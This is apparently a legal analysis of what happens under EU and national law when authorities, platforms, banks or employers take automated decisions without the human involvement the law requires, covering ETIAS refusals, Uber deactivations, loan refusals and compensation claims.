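The Court's rulings on asylum interviews involve something closer to a missing human. In *Addis* (2020), Germany had rejected an asylum application as inadmissible without the required personal interview. The Court held that the national court must annul the rejection and send the case back, unless the applicant could present all their arguments in person at a proper hearing on appeal and those arguments could not change the result. In 2023 it applied the same rule to transfers of asylum seekers between member states. But if the authority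 had only failed to hand over an information leaflet, a court could annul the transfer only if this had prevented the person from making arguments that could have changed the outcome.

The Court therefore protects some procedural steps more than others. An official's individual assessment is more like the interview than the leaflet, because that is when the authority considers the person's circumstances. This is a good argument for treating the assessment as an essential safeguard. However, none of these judgments was about a missing human, and the interview rule depends partly on how precisely EU asylum law regulates interviews.

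### Does a breach of the GDPR make the decision unlawful?

The traveller could also argue that the decision is invalid because the authority processed personal data unlawfully. The Court considered a related argument in its 2023 judgment in C-60/22. Germany's asylum office had rejected an application on the basis of an electronic file. It had not produced a complete record of its processing activities, as Article 30 of the GDPR requires, or an agreement on joint responsibility for the data under Article 26. The Administrative Court in Wiesbaden thought that it might be unable to use the file and would then have to annul the rejection.

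The Court of Justice held that these breaches did not make the processing unlawful. Processing is lawful if it has one of the legal grounds in Article 6 and complies with the principles and related rules in the same chapter of the GDPR. The record-keeping duty is in a separate chapter on general obligations, and breaching it carries a lower maximum fine. A missing record does not by itself show that anyone's rights were infringed. People can rely on other remedies, such as an order from the regulator or compensation. German law ruled out fines against the asylum office, but this did not change the outcome.

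Article 22 falls between these two groups. It is not in the chapter that the Court associated with lawfulness, so an authority could argue that a solely automated refusal leaves the processing lawful. But it is in the chapter on individual rights, and breaching it carries the higher maximum fine. A person who receives a forbidden automated decision has had a right infringed, which is not necessarily true of someone whose data are missing from a record. It would also be strange to call the processing lawful when *SCHUFA* treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition.

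Even if the traveller won this argument, the GDPR would directly give them a right to have data erased or its use restricted, which does not cancel a refusal. A simpler argument is that Article 22 forbids the decision itself, whatever the status of the data behind it. A national court would then have to decide what happens to an administrative decision that EU law did not allow the authority to take.

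### What do French, German and Italian law provide?

In French law, the express rule on nullity concerns the failure to disclose the use of an algorithm, not the absence of a human. Article 47 of the 1978 data protection act, as amended in 2018, allows authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone if they do not use sensitive data and meet several other conditions. One condition is that the decision must state that an algorithm was used. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without this statement has been null. A tax notice that nobody checked can therefore be valid if it includes the statement and meets the other conditions.

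If the person then appeals within the administration, the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The French Constitutional Council relied on this rule when it upheld the law in June 2018. It also noted that people could go to court and that authorities had to explain the algorithm's main features on request. If secrecy prevented this explanation, the authority could not decide by algorithm alone. The Council added that authorities must keep control of the algorithm, which excludes systems that revise their own rules without human control and approval.

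For other procedural defects, French courts apply the Council of State's 2011 *Danthony* ruling. A defect makes a decision unlawful if it could have influenced the result or if it deprived the person of a guarantee. The second ground helps an applicant whose case no official assessed, because the applicant does not have to show that an assessment would have changed the result. The court would still have to accept that the assessment is a guarantee for the individual and not just a matter of internal organisation.

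In Germany, by contrast, section 44 of the Administrative Procedure Act makes a decision void only if it has a particularly serious defect that is also manifest. A refusal signed by an official who never read the file would not normally be void, because the defect is not visible. The traveller would have to challenge it, usually within a month. Even then, section 46 rules out annulment for a purely procedural error that clearly did not affect the substance of the decision. Germany told the CJEU that any doubt about whether the error had an effect counts against the authority.

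Section 35a, added in 2017, allows fully automated decisions only if a law permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of assessment. If an authority breaches this section, a court has to decide whether it made a procedural error or used a power it did not have. Section 46 can preserve the decision only if the error was procedural. This distinction matters least in practice where the authority had discretion, because it is seldom clear that a human would have reached the same result, so Section 46 would seldom preserve the decision anyway.

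Italian courts have addressed the absence of a human more directly. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and some had to move far from home. In September 2018 the Regional Administrative Court of Lazio annulled results of the procedure. It held that even a perfect computer procedure could not fully replace the inquiry and judgement of a human official. The ruling comes close to annulling a decision solely because it lacked a human, but the judges also objected to the lack of transparency and reasons.

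The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, was more willing to accept automation. In April 2019 it ruled for another group of teachers on narrower grounds. It held that the ministry could use an algorithm, but that the procedure was invalid because nobody could understand how the algorithm had allocated the posts. In December 2019 the Council added, drawing partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, that the decision-making process must include a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or rejecting the automated result. Italy later wrote this principle into its public procurement code, and its 2025 law on AI makes a person solely responsible for administrative decisions that AI supports.

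Italy also has a harmless-error rule. Under Article 21-octies of its administrative procedure act, a court does not annul a decision for a procedural breach if the law left the authority no choice and the content clearly could not have been different. An Italian court could therefore require human involvement in principle and still uphold an automated decision made without it.

### Should a missing human always make a decision invalid?

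The most practical argument for automatic invalidity is that authorities can easily ignore a requirement if breaching it has no consequence. An authority that can skip the human check and later defend the result as correct saves money on every case that nobody challenges. It can also argue that the official would have agreed with the software anyway. Experiments show that people often miss a system's errors, so this would frequently be true, and offices whose staff check least carefully would have the strongest defence. A court that considers the outcome should therefore ask what a careful official could have decided, not what the staff of that office usually do.

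Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, warn of a *trompe-l'œil*, or optical illusion, when a human formally takes a decision whose content increasingly comes from earlier automated steps. In their view, any kind of human review requires detailed reasons for the decision, especially about the information and data used. A court could therefore treat a refusal without individual reasons as a sign that nobody assessed the case.

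*Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022), a paper for the European Law Institute, an independent law reform organisation, argues against automatic invalidity. Under its second principle, a decision should not lose its legal effect solely because it is automated. The paper extends this to duties such as human review, so that breaching them does not affect the decision's validity unless the law provides otherwise, although the breach may have other consequences.

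This principle is not binding, and it comes from international rules on electronic contracts, where both sides usually want the transaction to stand. A person refused a benefit or entry to a country has no similar interest in upholding the decision. The paper also accepts that the law can rule out fully automated decisions, and its first principle would prohibit or limit a system that cannot comply with the law. The paper is therefore more persuasive about laws that provide for human review on request than about laws that forbid the authority to decide automatically.

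Mass decisions raise a stronger objection. Galetta and Hofmann cite Norwegian research finding that the state educational loan fund already processed more than 70% of applications automatically. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. If a missing safeguard made all these loan decisions void, thousands of students might not know whether they had a valid loan. The authority would also have to repeat cases that nobody had complained about.

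Annulment causes much less disruption than nullity, because it normally helps only the people who challenge their decisions in time. A court can sometimes also leave a defective act in force until the authority replaces it, as in *Tilly-Sabco*. The Court of Justice lets national courts do this for breaches of EU law only in exceptional cases, such as a 2012 case about a Belgian programme against nitrate pollution. It would also be odd to leave an individual refusal in force after the person has won the case.

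A strict nullity rule could harm people who received favourable decisions. A student whose loan was approved by software has no interest in a human check, but under this rule the approval would never have had effect. The authority could then use its own breach to demand the money back. German law, for example, often protects people who relied on an unlawful but favourable decision, but that protection works less well if the decision never legally existed. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell reaches a similar result by attributing an automated decision to the organisation that uses the system, so the organisation cannot disown it just because a machine made it.

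Automatic annulment can also achieve very little. If the law requires a refusal and the facts are correct, the authority will issue the same refusal after a human has reviewed the case, and the applicant will have spent time and money to change only the procedure. That is a reason for an exception where the authority had no choice, but not for a general rule that applicants must prove that the lack of human intervention affected the decision.

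On balance, a court should annul an unfavourable decision on a timely challenge if the law required an individual human assessment beforehand and nobody made one. The authority could still save the decision by proving that no lawful assessment could have led to a different result. This would protect an essential safeguard without making authorities repeat a procedure that could not change the result. Nullity is too sweeping for most public decisions. This rule is a proposal based on the case law, and the Court of Justice has not adopted it.

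### Can a human repair the decision on appeal?

Authorities often answer a complaint by having someone read the file and confirm the original result. For the EU's own bodies, this is too late once the case is in court. The late signatures in the ICI case did not help the Commission, and a related 1995 judgment, T-36/91, held that the Commission could not remedy a breach of the rights of the defence during the court proceedings.

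National laws often give authorities more leeway. Section 45 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets them make up for certain omissions, such as a missing hearing or missing reasons, until proceedings end in the last court that examines the facts. Section 45 does not list a missing human assessment, so an authority would have to argue that it resembles one of the listed omissions. French law provides for human reconsideration on appeal, and the first decision can be lawful without any human involvement.

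That difference should determine whether a later human review can fix the breach. If a law only gives people a right to request human intervention, a proper review after the request satisfies the law, even if it comes somewhat late. If a law requires a human to decide before the decision takes effect, a later review can at most produce a valid new decision from that day on. The person was still refused without the required human decision. If they missed a wedding or a job interview in the meantime, that could support a claim for compensation.

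The later review must also examine the case itself, because merely approving the decision again does not repair the defect. The reviewer should consider any new documents from the applicant and, ideally, should not be the official who made the mistake.

A hearing before a judge does not necessarily make up for the missing human intervention. In *Addis*, a hearing could make up for the missing interview because the applicant would be able to present all the arguments in person. But many administrative courts only check whether the authority acted lawfully and do not decide for themselves whether a traveller is a security risk. If such a court found that nobody had assessed the risk, it would have to send the case back to the authority.

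### What would happen to the traveller's refusal?

The result depends on how the hit arose as well as on how the court classifies the human requirement. Three versions of the traveller's case show the difference:

| What happened | Condition of the power to decide | Essential safeguard | Ordinary procedural step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent out a refusal based on a screening rule, and no official was involved | Invalid | Annulled | Annulled, unless an official could not have approved the application |
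| An official confirmed a screening rule hit without reading the file | Invalid, if the court looks beyond the click | Annulled | Probably annulled, because an official could have approved the application |
| An official confirmed a correct alert for a stolen passport without reading the file | Invalid, if the court looks beyond the click | Annulled, but the authority must refuse again | The refusal stands |

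The classification matters most in the case of the stolen passport. The ETIAS Regulation requires a refusal if the alert is correct and concerns the traveller's passport, so a careful check would not have changed the outcome. A German court could uphold the refusal under its rule on harmless errors, and an Italian court could do the same under Article 21-octies. A French court might still annul it if it regarded the manual check as a guarantee. If the alert concerned someone else's passport, the traveller would win under any of the three readings, because the official would have discovered the mistake by checking.

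A traveller flagged by a screening rule has a good case even if the court treats the human as an ordinary procedural step, because the official must assess the risk individually and may decide either way. If the software flagged the traveller as a young construction worker from a particular city, for example, a return ticket and a permanent job at home could have persuaded a careful official that the traveller would not overstay. The traveller would be wise to submit such evidence with the appeal, even though the authority should have to prove that it could not have changed the decision.

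It would therefore be sensible for the traveller to make three arguments in order. The first is that the ETIAS Regulation gives software no power to refuse anyone because of a screening rule, and that an official's click without reviewing the case does not change this. The second is that individual assessment is an essential safeguard. If the court rejects both, the traveller can still argue that the result could have been different with proper review. *Ligue des droits humains* supports the second argument, because the Court relied heavily on individual human review when it upheld the screening of air passengers. *M.G. and N.R.* will be the authority's best reply, although a refused traveller is not asking for release from detention and the authority can decide again at once.

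The court would most likely annul the refusal rather than grant the authorisation itself. The National Unit would then have to process the application properly and make a new decision, and it could refuse again for reasons that withstand review. The annulled refusal should not count against the traveller in that procedure or in later applications. The traveller should also ask the authority to correct the record, because the old refusal may otherwise produce another hit.

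## What happens to a refused loan, a closed account or a dismissal?

The GDPR forbids certain automated decisions but does not regulate whether a private company's decision is valid if it breaches that ban. EU law does so in some other fields. For example, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes agreements that unlawfully restrict competition "automatically void". When a company breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, national contract and employment law largely determine whether the courier still has a contract and whether the bank must reconsider the loan application.

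### How do national laws treat a prohibited act?

Section 134 of the German Civil Code makes a legal transaction void if it breaches a statutory prohibition, unless the statute leads to a different conclusion. The prohibition can be in an EU regulation such as the GDPR. German courts ask whether the purpose of the prohibition requires the transaction to be void. A sale after legal closing time is valid because the rule only concerns opening hours. But if a builder and a customer agree to hide the payment from the tax office, the contract is void and the builder cannot sue for the price.

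German courts have made a similar distinction in cases about the sale of debts. If a doctor sells unpaid bills without the patients' consent, the sale is void because it reveals medical secrets that criminal law protects. In 2007, however, the Federal Court of Justice held that a bank could validly sell its claims against a borrower, even if passing on the borrower's details breached data protection law.

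France's highest civil court was stricter in 2013, when it held that a company's sale of a customer list was void because the company had not first declared the file to the data protection authority, as the law then required. Under Article 1179 of the French Civil Code, the purpose of the rule also determines who can rely on nullity. Anyone with a legitimate interest can do so if the rule protects the general interest, but only the protected person can if it protects only a private interest.

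Article 3:40 of the Dutch Civil Code distinguishes between contracts and one-sided acts such as giving notice. An act that breaches a mandatory statutory provision is normally null. But if the provision protects only one party to a contract, the contract is voidable, so it stands unless the protected party has it annulled. Here too, the purpose of the provision can lead to a different result. A platform's notice ending a courier's contract is a one-sided act, so if it breaches a mandatory provision, it is normally null under Dutch law.

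### Does Article 22 require nullity?

A platform could argue that Article 22 concerns only how it reaches a decision. It could compare the ban to a rule on opening hours, since it may still end a contract with a courier who commits fraud as long as it does not leave the decision to software. It could add that the GDPR already provides for fines, compensation and orders from regulators.

The courier has a good answer, because Article 22 applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and exists to protect people from those effects. If the termination stands, the courier remains subject to the kind of decision that the GDPR prohibits. This differs from a sale after closing time, where the customer does not need protection from the sale.

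A German case on collective redundancies supports the courier. The Federal Labour Court had to decide whether a dismissal was void under section 134 because the employer had not sent the employment agency a copy of certain information, so it asked the Court of Justice whether that duty protected individual workers. In July 2023 the Court answered that it did not, because the copy only helped the agency to prepare. Article 22 would easily meet the test of protecting individuals, since it is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights.

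As with public decisions, automatic nullity could harm people who received a favourable decision, such as a borrower whose loan the bank's software approved. The Dutch solution avoids this because the borrower could choose whether to have the contract annulled. A German court could reach a similar result by holding that the purpose of Article 22 does not require nullity for favourable decisions.

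EU law allows national legislatures to penalise a procedural failure with nullity. Czech law makes a consumer loan void if the lender did not properly assess the borrower's creditworthiness. In *Nárokuj* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted this sanction even though the borrower had repaid the loan in full and suffered no harm. The sanction protects borrowers because its only effect on them is to remove their duty to pay interest and charges.

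On balance, if no exception applied, a termination should not bind the person when software alone decided it or an employee only approved the software's result. If an exception applied and the company's only failure was to ignore a later request for human intervention, the termination is probably valid, but the person can still demand the review. The company cannot avoid this duty in its terms and conditions. Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues argue in *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* that workers cannot waive the safeguards in Article 22(3).

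### The Uber and Ola cases

On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to reopen the accounts of six drivers, ruling that it had used solely automated decisions to deactivate them for alleged fraud. *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG* (Zwenne, 2022) reproduces the operative part of the judgment, which annulled those decisions. The court gave Uber one week from service of the judgment to reverse the deactivations, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day of delay, according to Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project*. It also awarded the drivers more than €100,000 in total.

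The judgment is a weak precedent because Uber did not appear. Nobody argued that humans had made the decisions or that annulment was the wrong remedy, and a Dutch court normally grants an undefended claim unless it seems unlawful or unfounded. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber respond to ADCU Dutch court ruling* (2021), Uber said it had not known about the case and would contest the ruling. Annulment also fits Article 3:40 poorly, because if the terminations were null under that article, they never had effect and the court had nothing to annul.

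Fifteen days later, the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a case that Uber did defend. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, which employees in a specialist team then investigated. Two of them had to agree before Uber deactivated an account, and if they disagreed, a third investigated. The court accepted this as real human involvement. It assumed that software alone imposed the temporary block that followed a fraud signal, but held that the block had no lasting effect and therefore fell outside Article 22.

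On the same day, the court found that Ola had made a fully automated decision about its drivers and ordered the company to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of the Uber ruling on 4 April 2023. For three of the four drivers who appealed, the court found that Uber had deactivated them and ended their contracts based solely on automated processing. Uber's staff had made the decisions remotely from an office in Kraków, and the court did not consider their part "much more than a purely symbolic act", TaxiPoint reported. There was no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him first, which made human intervention sufficiently plausible,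 as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

The three drivers did not get their accounts back through this ruling. Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the appeals concerned requests for information about the companies' algorithms. The court ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight. It rejected Uber's trade secrets defence because withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary. A finding that a platform breached Article 22 therefore does not by itself reopen an account, and a driver who wants reinstatement has to claim it.

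Even the order to provide information was hard to enforce. Uber sent two of the drivers more details about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, and again argued that the decisions were not automated. On 5 October 2023 the District Court held that Uber owed the two drivers €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days. The judge refused to cap the penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers.

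The District Court's view of temporary blocks is now also in doubt. The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber in August 2026 covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud. Drivers cannot earn through the app while blocked, and the authority considered this effect significant, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed, so the courts may yet decide how long a block must last to count as significant.

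In a newer Dutch case, the foundation WIE International is suing Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries over automated pay and the allocation of rides. According to its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation wants Uber to stop these practices, delete the data behind them and pay compensation. It does not ask the court to annul individual decisions. That makes sense, because annulling the price of a ride that ended three years ago would not help the driver.

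### Can the courier get the account back?

The courier's position depends partly on what the platform did overnight. If the software only blocked access, it did not end the contract, and the courier can demand access under that contract. If the courier also received a message saying the contract was over, that message is a termination, and a court has to decide whether it is valid.

The courier needs a rule that prohibits the automated termination, because the argument that a computer cannot end a contract is not a reliable one. In a 2012 case about an airline's booking system, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated automated declarations as coming from the company that uses the system. At present the prohibition is mainly found in Article 22 of the GDPR. In countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive, the national rule that a human must decide will be stronger. The platform's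 duty under that directive to rectify a decision may also make it unnecessary to argue about whether the termination is void.

Court proceedings can take years, so the courier may want to ask for an interim order to reopen the account. The platform might object that it cannot be expected to work with someone who defrauded its customers. A Dutch court can refuse to let a party rely on a rule if doing so would be unacceptable under the standards of reasonableness and fairness. But the platform would have to present evidence of the fraud, which it may never have examined.

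The platform can close a reopened account again if a competent employee considers the case and gives proper notice. The date of the valid termination can still make a large difference to how much the courier recovers. Suppose the courier earns €600 a week, the contract requires two weeks' notice, and the software closes the account on 1 March. On 22 March an employee reviews the case and gives notice, so the contract ends on 5 April. If the first closure was void, the contract lasted five more weeks, in which the courier would have earned €3,000. If it was unlawful but valid, the platform could argue that an employee would have given notice on 1 March, and that the courier lost only two weeks' earnings, or €1,200. The courier would recover the full €3,000 only if the contract or national law entitled them to work or pay during those five weeks.

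### What if the courier is an employee?

When software closes a worker's account, courts often do not need to decide what Article 22 requires, because the closure usually breaks an older employment law rule on dismissals. In November 2020, a court in Palermo held that a courier whom the delivery platform Glovo had disconnected was in fact an employee, and it treated the disconnection as an oral dismissal. Italian law requires dismissals to be in writing, so the dismissal had no effect, and the court ordered Glovo to reinstate him.

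Other countries have different rules:

| Country | Relevant rule | Likely result of a dismissal through the app |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Notice needs a signature on paper; if there is a works council, the employer must hear it first | Void |
| Netherlands | The employer normally needs the employee's written consent, official permission or an urgent reason | The employee can ask a court for annulment or fair compensation, usually within two months |
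| France | A dismissal is null only if a statute says so or it violates a fundamental freedom | Usually compensation; reinstatement only if both sides agree |

These rules do not directly address rubber-stamping. A German manager who signs a stack of dismissal letters produced by software has met the written-form requirement. The employee would have to show that there were no proper grounds for dismissal or rely on Article 22, and normally has only three weeks to go to court. In France, an employee could argue that Article 22 protects a fundamental freedom, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees data protection, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

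An employer may not be able to repair an invalid dismissal by having a human make the decision afterwards. In *Tomann* (2025), another German case on collective redundancies, the Court of Justice held that an employer who had dismissed someone without notifying the authorities could not make the dismissal effective by notifying them later. If courts treat a missing human decision in the same way, the employer has to issue a new dismissal.

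Self-employed platform workers cannot use these protections and have to rely on contract law and Article 22. On 27 January 2026, in a case brought by the trade union FNV, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees (Eurofound, 2026).

### Can the loan applicant get a loan?

If a loan refusal is void, the applicant gains little, because a loan contract still requires the bank's agreement. Under German law, an application that the bank neither accepts nor validly rejects eventually expires.

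A court can force a company to enter into a contract only if the law gives the other person a right to one. EU law generally entitles anyone legally resident in the EU to a basic bank account, and in Germany the financial supervisor can order a bank to open one. There is no comparable right to a loan, because the bank has to consider whether the applicant can repay it.

A Finnish case illustrates the usual outcome. A man applied for credit to buy building materials online, and the lender's scoring system rejected him on the basis of factors such as his sex, age, first language and place of residence. Nobody assessed his own income or payment history. In 2018 the national discrimination tribunal prohibited the lender from using this method and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000, but it did not order the lender to give him credit.

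The loan applicant should therefore ask for a new decision. The right to human intervention supports this request if the bank relied on the GDPR's exceptions for contract or consent. The new consumer credit rules also support it where national law has implemented them.

The bank's duty to reconsider the application is less certain if no exception applied and the consumer credit rules are not yet in force. The bank has then committed the more serious breach, but Article 22 does not expressly require it to reconsider. This could leave the applicant worse off than someone whom the bank had lawfully rejected by software, which would be perverse. A court could avoid that result by relying on Article 79 of the GDPR, which guarantees an effective judicial remedy, and ordering the bank to have a human decide the application.

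The applicant may also want to stop the bank from running the same software again. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not give people a right to a court order preventing future unlawful processing, but that national law may provide one. German courts have long granted such orders under general civil law. An applicant in a country without a similar remedy might have to ask the data protection authority to intervene.

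An employee must be meaningfully involved in the new decision and should disregard the earlier automated refusal. If the applicant's income is too low, the bank can refuse again. If market rates have risen since the first application, the bank can offer a higher interest rate, and the applicant would have to claim the difference as compensation.

### Which country's law applies?

Under the GDPR, a courier can sue at home or in a country where the platform has an establishment, which is how British drivers came to sue Uber in Amsterdam. Wherever the courier sues, the law named in the platform's terms usually governs the contract, because the EU's Rome I Regulation generally respects that choice. If the terms choose Dutch law, a self-employed courier in Lyon may have to argue about Article 3:40 of the Dutch Civil Code before a French court.

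A choice of law cannot deprive an employee of the mandatory dismissal rules of the country where they normally work. If the courier in Lyon is an employee, French dismissal law still applies where it is more favourable to them. A consumer similarly keeps the mandatory protection of the country where they live if the lender directs its business there. For the loan applicant, the choice of law affects whether a court can order the bank to reconsider the refusal and stop using the software more than it affects whether the refusal is valid.

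## Can the person get compensation, and can the regulator punish the breach?

A person can claim compensation for a breach even if the decision stands, but claims often fail or are reduced because the person has to show that the lack of human intervention made a difference. Regulators do not have to show this, and can fine the organisation even if nobody suffered harm. However, their fines and orders rarely change the decision that someone complained about.

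### What counts as damage?

Article 82 of the GDPR sets three conditions for compensation: a breach of the regulation, damage, and a causal link between the two. The Court of Justice explained them in *Österreichische Post* (2023). Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer which political parties people were likely to favour, and one man was offended by the party it linked him to. The Court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

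Later judgments accepted several kinds of non-material damage, meaning harm other than financial loss. They include a well-founded fear that someone will misuse the data, and loss of control over data that nobody has misused. Anger, anxiety and distress can also count, but Reed Smith's *ECJ tightens rules on GDPR injunctions and damages* says the person must prove both the feelings and their cause.

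The newest judgment, *Brillen Rottler* of 19 March 2026, helps people whose request for human intervention goes unanswered. According to the CJEU's summary, a man subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, soon asked for access to his data and claimed compensation when the company refused. The CJEU held that Article 82 also covers damage from a refusal to act on a request, even if no unlawful processing caused the damage. Its examples were the rights to access, rectification, erasure, restriction and portability. It did not mention Article 22, but that article is in the GDPR chapter on individual rights, which the court was discussing. A bank that ignores a request for human intervention should therefore be liable for any damage that results.

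The Court also held that people cannot get compensation for damage if their own conduct was its determining cause. The optician argued that the man made such requests systematically to claim compensation. Someone who applies to 40 lenders just to collect automated refusals could face the same objection, but an applicant who needs the money would not.

In *Scalable Capital*, a case about stolen customer data, the Court held that compensation must cover the damage in full but does not serve to punish, the legal news site JD Supra reports. The degree of fault does not affect the amount. If the harm is the same, a bank that dismissed all its reviewers to save money therefore owes an applicant the same compensation as a bank that mislaid a request for human review.

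### Would a human have decided differently?

Suppose the bank's software refuses the loan applicant, who then borrows elsewhere and pays €900 more in interest. The bank argues that an employee would also have refused. If that is true, the lack of human intervention did not cause the loss.

The comparison depends on which rule the bank broke. If no exception allowed the automated decision, the court should ask what an employee would have decided at the time of the application. If an exception applied and the bank only ignored a later request for human intervention, the court should ask what a timely review would have achieved. In that case, the bank would not be liable for a loss the applicant suffered before the one-month deadline to respond.

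The CJEU requires the claimant to prove that the breach caused the damage, but it has not decided who must prove what a human would have done. National rules of evidence therefore apply, as long as they do not make claims excessively difficult. A court could reasonably order the bank to disclose how its employees decided similar applications, because only the bank has that information.

LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a ruling by a German regional court (Landgericht, or LG), concerned a woman who sued SCHUFA after several banks had all refused her consumer loans of around €3,000. The court presumed that banks rely on a score they pay for, and SCHUFA did not rebut this. SCHUFA also breached Article 22(3) because it had no procedure for people to obtain human intervention in the calculation of a score. However, the court awarded nothing for the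 refused loans, because the banks might also have refused them after a lawful procedure.

### Can a court compensate a lost chance?

Some national laws, including French law, compensate people for losing a real chance of a better outcome. This changes the result considerably in the example of the €900 loss:

| Chance that an employee would have approved the loan | Award if approval must be more likely than not | Award for the lost chance |
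|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing | €180 |
| 40% | Nothing | €360 |
| 70% | €900 | €630 |

The CJEU has not decided whether a lost chance counts as damage under Article 82. "Damage" has a single EU meaning, so the answer should not depend on whether national law recognises lost chances. In *INGSTEEL* (2024), the Court held that national law may not rule out compensation for a bidder unlawfully denied the chance to compete. The case concerned public procurement rules, but the loan applicant's position is similar, since the bank unlawfully denied them the chance to persuade a person.

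The main objection is that nearly everyone refused by software loses at least a small chance of a different decision. If that were enough, almost every breach would lead to compensation, contrary to *Österreichische Post*. A court could avoid this by requiring evidence of a real chance. An applicant who earned less than the bank's fixed minimum income had no chance, while an applicant the software had confused with a namesake had a very good chance.

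### What is distress worth?

Distress can be easier to link to the breach, because a person may suffer from the way a decision was made even if the outcome was right. The Bayreuth court awarded the woman €3,000 because she felt powerless against the automated processing and could not tell which data counted for or against her. But the breach did not cause a person's disappointment at not getting a loan if an employee would also have refused it.

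The court's calculation is open to criticism. It took SCHUFA's many breaches into account, although under the case law summarised in LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025), neither the seriousness of a breach nor the number of breaches against the same person should affect the amount. It also reduced the award because a lawful procedure would probably not have helped her, but she could have felt just as powerless whether or not it would have helped.

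In the Bamberg case, SCHUFA had given a man a score of 9.91%, although it had no record of missed payments. The court awarded him €1,000 for loss of control over his data and ordered SCHUFA to stop producing and passing on his scores by solely automated means. It treated the disclosure of the unlawful scores to the banks as the harm, so it did not need to decide whether they would otherwise have lent to him. This reasoning is less useful against a bank or delivery platform that does not share its software's result with others. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports another award of €1,000, by a court in Bremen.

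Higher German courts have been stricter. OLG München (2025), a preliminary opinion by Munich's higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht, or OLG), requires claimants to show that a particular business based its decision entirely or decisively on the score. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) goes further, allowing claimants to demand an end to automated scoring only if a score has a direct legal effect without anyone else independently intervening. This is hard to reconcile with *SCHUFA*, unless a bank that merely follows the score does not count as intervening independently.

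Germany's Federal Court of Justice may have made proof easier for consumers. On 21 October 2026 it set aside four judgments about explanations of SCHUFA scores and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA need not disclose more for now, but that the court strengthened consumers' position on evidence. The lawsuits concerned access to information, but claimants seeking compensation face similar problems of proof. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), considers the rulings a dangerous precedent.

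Even a successful claim may not be worth the expense. The Bayreuth court rejected most of the woman's other demands and ordered her to pay three quarters of the legal costs. Her share was probably more than the €3,000 she won, based on the usual German fee scales.

### Does the traveller have an easier claim?

Article 63 of the ETIAS Regulation provides for compensation for material or non-material damage caused by an act incompatible with the regulation. The traveller could therefore base a claim on the missing manual assessment, without proving that the refusal was a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

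The traveller still has to prove that the missing assessment caused their loss. Suppose the refusal made them miss a wedding and lose €700 on flights and a hotel. If a careful official would have approved the application, the traveller has a good claim for the €700 and perhaps for missing the wedding. But if the system had correctly reported a stolen passport, the official would have had to refuse anyway, so the missing assessment caused neither loss.

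### What do the new product liability rules add?

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, even if they were not at fault. Member states must implement it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A platform that develops fraud-detection software for its own use can count as a manufacturer.

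However, the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Pure financial loss, discrimination and infringements of privacy are not in themselves grounds for a claim. The loan applicant therefore cannot use the directive to recover extra interest, nor can the courier use it to recover lost earnings. A courier who developed depression after the closure might have a claim, but would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the illness.

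The directive is more useful when poor human oversight leads to a physical injury. For example, a hospital's AI system might wrongly classify a patient as low-risk and give the nurse no way to override it. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. The provider's oversight duty under Article 14 of the AI Act should qualify as such a requirement once it applies. A hospital's failure to provide enough trained nurses is not a product defect, so the patient would have to sue the hospital for that under other rules.

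Courts can also order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if a manufacturer refuses. A similar rule against the bank would help the loan applicant, but the directive does not provide one.

### What was lost with the AI Liability Directive?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The directive would have covered any kind of damage that national law compensates, which in some countries includes financial loss and discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

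The proposal would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. The proposal specifically mentioned systems that providers had not designed for effective human oversight. An applicant rejected by a scoring system might therefore have found it easier to sue the provider.

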